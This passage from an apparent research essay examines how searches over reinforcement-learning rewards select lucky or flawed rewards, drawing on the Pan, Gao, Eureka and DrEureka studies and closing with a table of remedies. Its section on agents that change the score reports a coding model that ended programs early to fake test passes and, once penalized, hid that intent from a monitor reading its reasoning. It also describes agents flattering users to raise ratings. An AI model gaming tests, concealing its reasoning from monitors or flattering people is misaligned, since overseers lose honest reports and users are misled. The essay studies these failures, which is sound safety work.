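though it is worth 100. If the designer trains ten new agents on it, their expected average is 100, because the luck that made it win has no effect on the new runs.

Choosing this reward does no harm when the others are no better, but it does when one of them is. Suppose the true reward is also in the set and is better than the rest by two standard errors, or about 112.6 points. It would get the highest score only about 12% of the time, because it has to beat the luckiest of 1,000 others. In the other 88% of cases, the designer keeps a worse reward because it scored higher. If the designer ran both rewards ten more times each, the true reward would come out ahead about 92% of the time.

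More candidates make the excess larger, but slowly. With a million equal rewards it is about 4.9 standard errors instead of 3.2.

Rewards usually differ in true value, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If the true values have variance $\tau^2$, the noise in each score has variance $s^2$, and both are normally distributed, the expected real share of the lead is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + s^2)$. Wang and colleagues, who had a language model write rewards for the DoorKey puzzle, provide estimates of this share. They trained agents on five rewards with five random seeds each (a seed fixes the random choices in a run). The reward accounted for 96% of the variation in results on the larger DoorKey grid and 7% on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

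With one run per reward, the top-scoring reward on DoorKey would keep nearly all of its apparent lead, while the top-scoring reward on Hopper would keep about 7%. Ten runs per reward would raise the Hopper figure to about 44%. These estimates are rough, since the interval for Hopper runs from 0 to 63% and success rates on DoorKey aren't normally distributed. But they suggest that the same search procedure can select rewards reliably on one task and almost at random on another.

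Booth and colleagues picked out an unusually large gap between two algorithms, and it shrank in new runs, probably in part because of the same kind of luck.

### A flawed measure

Fresh runs don't help if the score itself is wrong. The "never worse" guarantee assumes that the measured true return is what the designer wants, but many goals are hard to measure, so designers often measure a stand-in for them.

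Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them with another reward, which they treated as the true one. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases it fell sharply at a particular size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

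One of the four involved cars merging onto a highway. The designer wants short commutes, but the flawed reward measures the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to keep the merging car stopped on the ramp. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 18 meters per second. If it stays put, 20 cars travel at 20 and one at 0, so the average rises to about 19 even though one car never finishes its commute.

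In the COVID-19 simulation, the flawed reward left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks imposed strict rules earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept both infections and average restrictions low but would have been unpopular.

Network size and training time were both kinds of capability that mattered. In *Riverraid*, the true reward favored staying alive while moving smoothly, and the flawed one gave too little weight to smoothness. Larger networks caused no trouble there, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell while the flawed one kept rising.

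A designer might check a stand-in by measuring its correlation with the real goal. Pan and colleagues measured this on 30 runs of each agent they tested, and the correlation was usually positive even where the agent exploited the flaw in the stand-in. It was lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training. A correlation measured on ordinary behavior is therefore weak evidence about the behavior that a strong search will select, although agents did not exploit the flaw when the two rewards were very highly correlated.

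Pan and colleagues designed the flaws themselves, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often real measures fail. One of the five, the insulin simulation, is also debatable, more so than the traffic result. They treated a patient's expected costs as the true goal and medical risk as the flawed one, and larger networks lowered the risk by giving more insulin, which many patients would call a success.

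*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that, when an agent may choose any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Raising nearly any imperfect proxy can therefore lower the true reward in some cases, though the theorem doesn't show whether a given search will reach one of them.

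Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a search can go before it does. They let one large model play the part of human judgment, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and selected a language model's answers by the smaller models' scores. If the selection keeps the best of $n$ answers, the gain in true quality roughly follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

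where $d$ measures how hard the selection is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the models. True quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines, even though the score used for selection keeps rising. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers to choose from | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 |

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to answers, not rewards, so its numbers don't apply to an outer loop that selects rewards. But the outer loop also keeps whichever of many candidates does best on an imperfect score, so it may have a similar turning point.

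*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists later defenses, including penalties for moving far from the original model, groups of reward models that check one another, and retraining on examples that fooled the reward model. Most of these suit rewards learned from human judgments and do less for a hand-written score such as average speed. The paper also cites evidence that agents exploit flaws more strategically as they become more capable.

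### Why a second loop adds pressure

Pan's agents trained directly on the flawed reward, without an outer loop. In a search over rewards, the flawed measure would be the outer score, and the agents would train on whatever rewards the search proposed. I would expect this to be less safe, even though the agents never receive the flawed measure as their reward.

A search over rewards can lead a weak learner to a flaw in the measure that it would have missed, just as it can lead the learner to a good behavior it would have missed. An agent that trains directly on a flawed measure has to find the flaw itself, and Pan's small networks never learned to block the ramp. But suppose one candidate reward happens to penalize the ramp car for accelerating. Even a small network can learn to keep the car still under that reward, which raises the average speed, so the search keeps the reward. The search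 in the Boxes world worked the same way when it found a reward that led agents to open empty boxes long before the food arrived.

For example, suppose one candidate reward in 500 leads the agent to the flaw. A designer who tries a single reward has a 0.2% chance of running into it. A search over 400 candidates has a 55% chance ($1 - 0.998^{400}$) of trying at least one such reward, and if exploiting the flaw scores well, the search will select that reward. No known experiment compares the two arrangements directly. Pan's traffic simulation would be a good place to do so, by searching over rewards for networks too small to find the trick on their own.

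### An agent that changes the score

In the traffic example, the average speed really went up. An agent can also interfere with the measurement, so that the score no longer matches what happened.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a case from OpenAI in which a language model learning to write code was rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. The model discovered that if it ended the program before the tests ran, the checker recorded a pass. The researchers caught this by having another model read its written reasoning. When they penalized reasoning that mentioned cheating, the model learned to cheat without writing down that it meant to.

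This happened in a single training loop, but an outer loop that scored rewards by passed tests would also give the top score to any reward whose agents found the early exit, because those agents would pass every test.

A score that comes from people is open to similar interference, as Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* about the user feedback in Silver and Sutton's proposal. This can happen without an agent coercing anyone. Suppose one reward produces an agent that helps people and gets an average rating of 4.0 out of 5, while another produces an agent that helps a little less, flatters more, and gets 4.4. The outer loop keeps the second reward even if neither agent knows about the ratings. Byrnes's objection is a prediction about very capable agents, but a search that selects on ratings is enough to produce the flattering agent.

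### Rewards that language models write

Many recent searches have a language model write the candidate rewards as program code and keep the ones with the best task score. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a robot task and part of the simulator's source code. The search then went as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards.
2. The program trains one agent on each and computes its task score, which plays the part of true return.
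3. GPT-4 receives the best reward, together with a record of how the task score and each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new ones.
4. After five rounds, the search starts over, five times in all.

This makes up to 400 rewards per task. The winners beat expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The result is more impressive because other researchers had tuned the learner's settings for the experts' rewards.

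Each candidate got only one training run. If 400 rewards were equally good, the best single run would score about three standard deviations above their shared average by luck. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward before reporting its score, so this luck doesn't inflate the published results, but the search may still have chosen the wrong reward because of it.

The task scores left out a good deal. A simulated humanoid, for example, was scored on how far it moved forward at each step. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic record with a person's plain-language comments asking for a safer and more stable way of running. The resulting humanoid was a bit slower, so it would have scored lower on the task. When 20 students from outside the project watched videos of both humanoids, a large majority preferred the slower one.

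In another task, two robot hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The score counts a success when the kettle's spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, even if no water comes out. A reward that trained the hands to hold a full kettle over the bucket would get a perfect score.

A robot that has to work outside the simulator makes such omissions costly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, explain that a simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so the search favors rewards without safety terms. They added instructions asking GPT-4 to include terms for stability and smoothness. They also varied the simulator's physics during training, for example the friction of the ground, so that the robot would cope with the real world. Then they tested four-legged robots on a five-meter track, where the target speed was 2 meters per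 second:

| How they trained the robot | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Original Eureka, without safety instructions or varied physics | 0.00 |
| Safety instructions, fixed physics | 1.21 |
| Safety instructions, varied physics (average of 16 versions) | 1.66 |
| Safety instructions, varied physics (best of 16) | 1.83 |
| Reward and physics settings by human experts | 1.32 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, so most of the improvement came from the safety instructions. But a safer reward alone was not enough. When GPT-4 chose how to vary the physics without knowing which ranges the robot could handle, 15 of the 16 versions moved dangerously, often triggering the robot's power cutoff.

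The best of 16 is also a selected result, because Ma and colleagues had no way to pick the best version in simulation and tried all 16 on the real robot. In a second task, where a robot hand turned a cube, the best version turned it 2.9 times as far as the experts' version. The average version turned it 1.4 times as far and dropped it sooner. The average is the better guide to what a designer would get from a single try.

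*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, a later system in which a language model also writes the performance measure from a description of the task. This saves people from having to define success in advance, but it removes the part of the method that was supposed to represent the designer's goal. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a related danger. When one model repeatedly judges another's output, its scores can keep rising while the real quality falls.

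Wang and colleagues kept a simple measure of success, which easily exposed some bad rewards. One reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward in DoorKey, so the agent walked in circles to collect points and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. It is the same problem as in the bicycle example, and here the outer score worked as its defenders say it should.

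### What the usual remedies fix

Researchers most often propose testing on held-out seeds or environments, limiting the candidates, stopping the search early, and having people inspect the reward.

| Remedy | Lucky scores | Flawed measure | Interference with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | Removes the excess | No help | No help |
| New environments | Removes the excess | Helps if the flaw shows there | Helps if the trick fails there |
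| Limits on the candidates | Helps slightly | Helps if they exclude rewards that lead to the flaw | Helps if they exclude rewards that lead to the trick |
| Stopping early | Helps slightly | Helps before the turning point | Helps before an agent finds the trick |
| Human inspection | No help | Helps if the flaw is visible | Helps if the agent can't mislead the inspector |

Retesting on new seeds takes little compute and works well against lucky scores, but only while the seeds stay new. If the designer retests several finalists and picks the best again, the winner's new score is again partly luck. With six equally good finalists, it is about 1.3 standard errors too high on average, so an unbiased estimate needs a third set of runs. Held-out results also become part of the search if the designer keeps changing the search after looking at them.

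Testing in new environments can reveal a flawed measure, but only where the flaw has consequences. The real track revealed one for Eureka's robot, because real motors don't tolerate what the simulated ones did. A hundred new simulated floors would not have revealed the humanoid's flaw, because the score would still have rewarded speed. The traffic agent would also have blocked the ramp on other highways, and a designer would have noticed the problem only by measuring commute times.

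Cutting the number of candidates does little to reduce the effect of luck. Going from 1,000 equally good rewards to 100 lowers the excess from 3.2 standard errors to 2.5. Restricting the candidates' form can do more, but the strictest restriction, potential-based shaping, doesn't help with a flawed measure because it preserves the optimal policy of whatever reward the designer starts from. If that reward is average speed, the optimal policy is still to block the ramp. The safety instructions in DrEureka are a looser restriction and clearly helped, but the search still ranked rewards by their score in simulation. With enough candidates, it would probably select those with the weakest safety terms.

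Stopping early is attractive if true performance rises and then falls. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes an algorithm that looks for the "hacking threshold" where the decline begins. Finding it requires some information about the real goal beyond the flawed score, such as careful human judgments of a few agents. In Pan's results, however, the true reward sometimes dropped with little warning, so a designer watching the trend would have noticed the problem too late.

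Inspection is easiest when the reward is readable code. A person could notice that a robot's reward contains no penalty for motor force, or that DoorKey's reward is given at every step. Reading is less reliable when the parts of a reward interact. Booth and colleagues found that experts wrote sensible-looking four-number rewards under which the best policy was to drink forever. A reward network like the one Zheng and colleagues trained can't be read this way. Inspecting the score is at least as useful as inspecting the reward. The kettle task's score is a one-line formula, and comparing it with the task description shows that it leaves out the water.

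Automatic inspection has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues used a rule that raised an alarm when an agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. On simulated running tasks, which have no pass-or-fail criterion, the alarm went off in every round, which led the language model to remove useful parts of the reward. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They rated each detector by how often it scored a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing gives 50%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

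None of these remedies is designed for an agent that interferes with the score. The more direct defense is to keep the measurement out of the agent's reach, for instance by running the tests in a separate program that the agent's code can't stop. This works for code and for robots on a track, but not when the measurement is a person's opinion and the agent's job is to talk to that person. Byrnes considers rewarding such an agent only for short-term results, which would give it less reason to plan around its users. He thinks this might reduce the danger but would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want these agents for.
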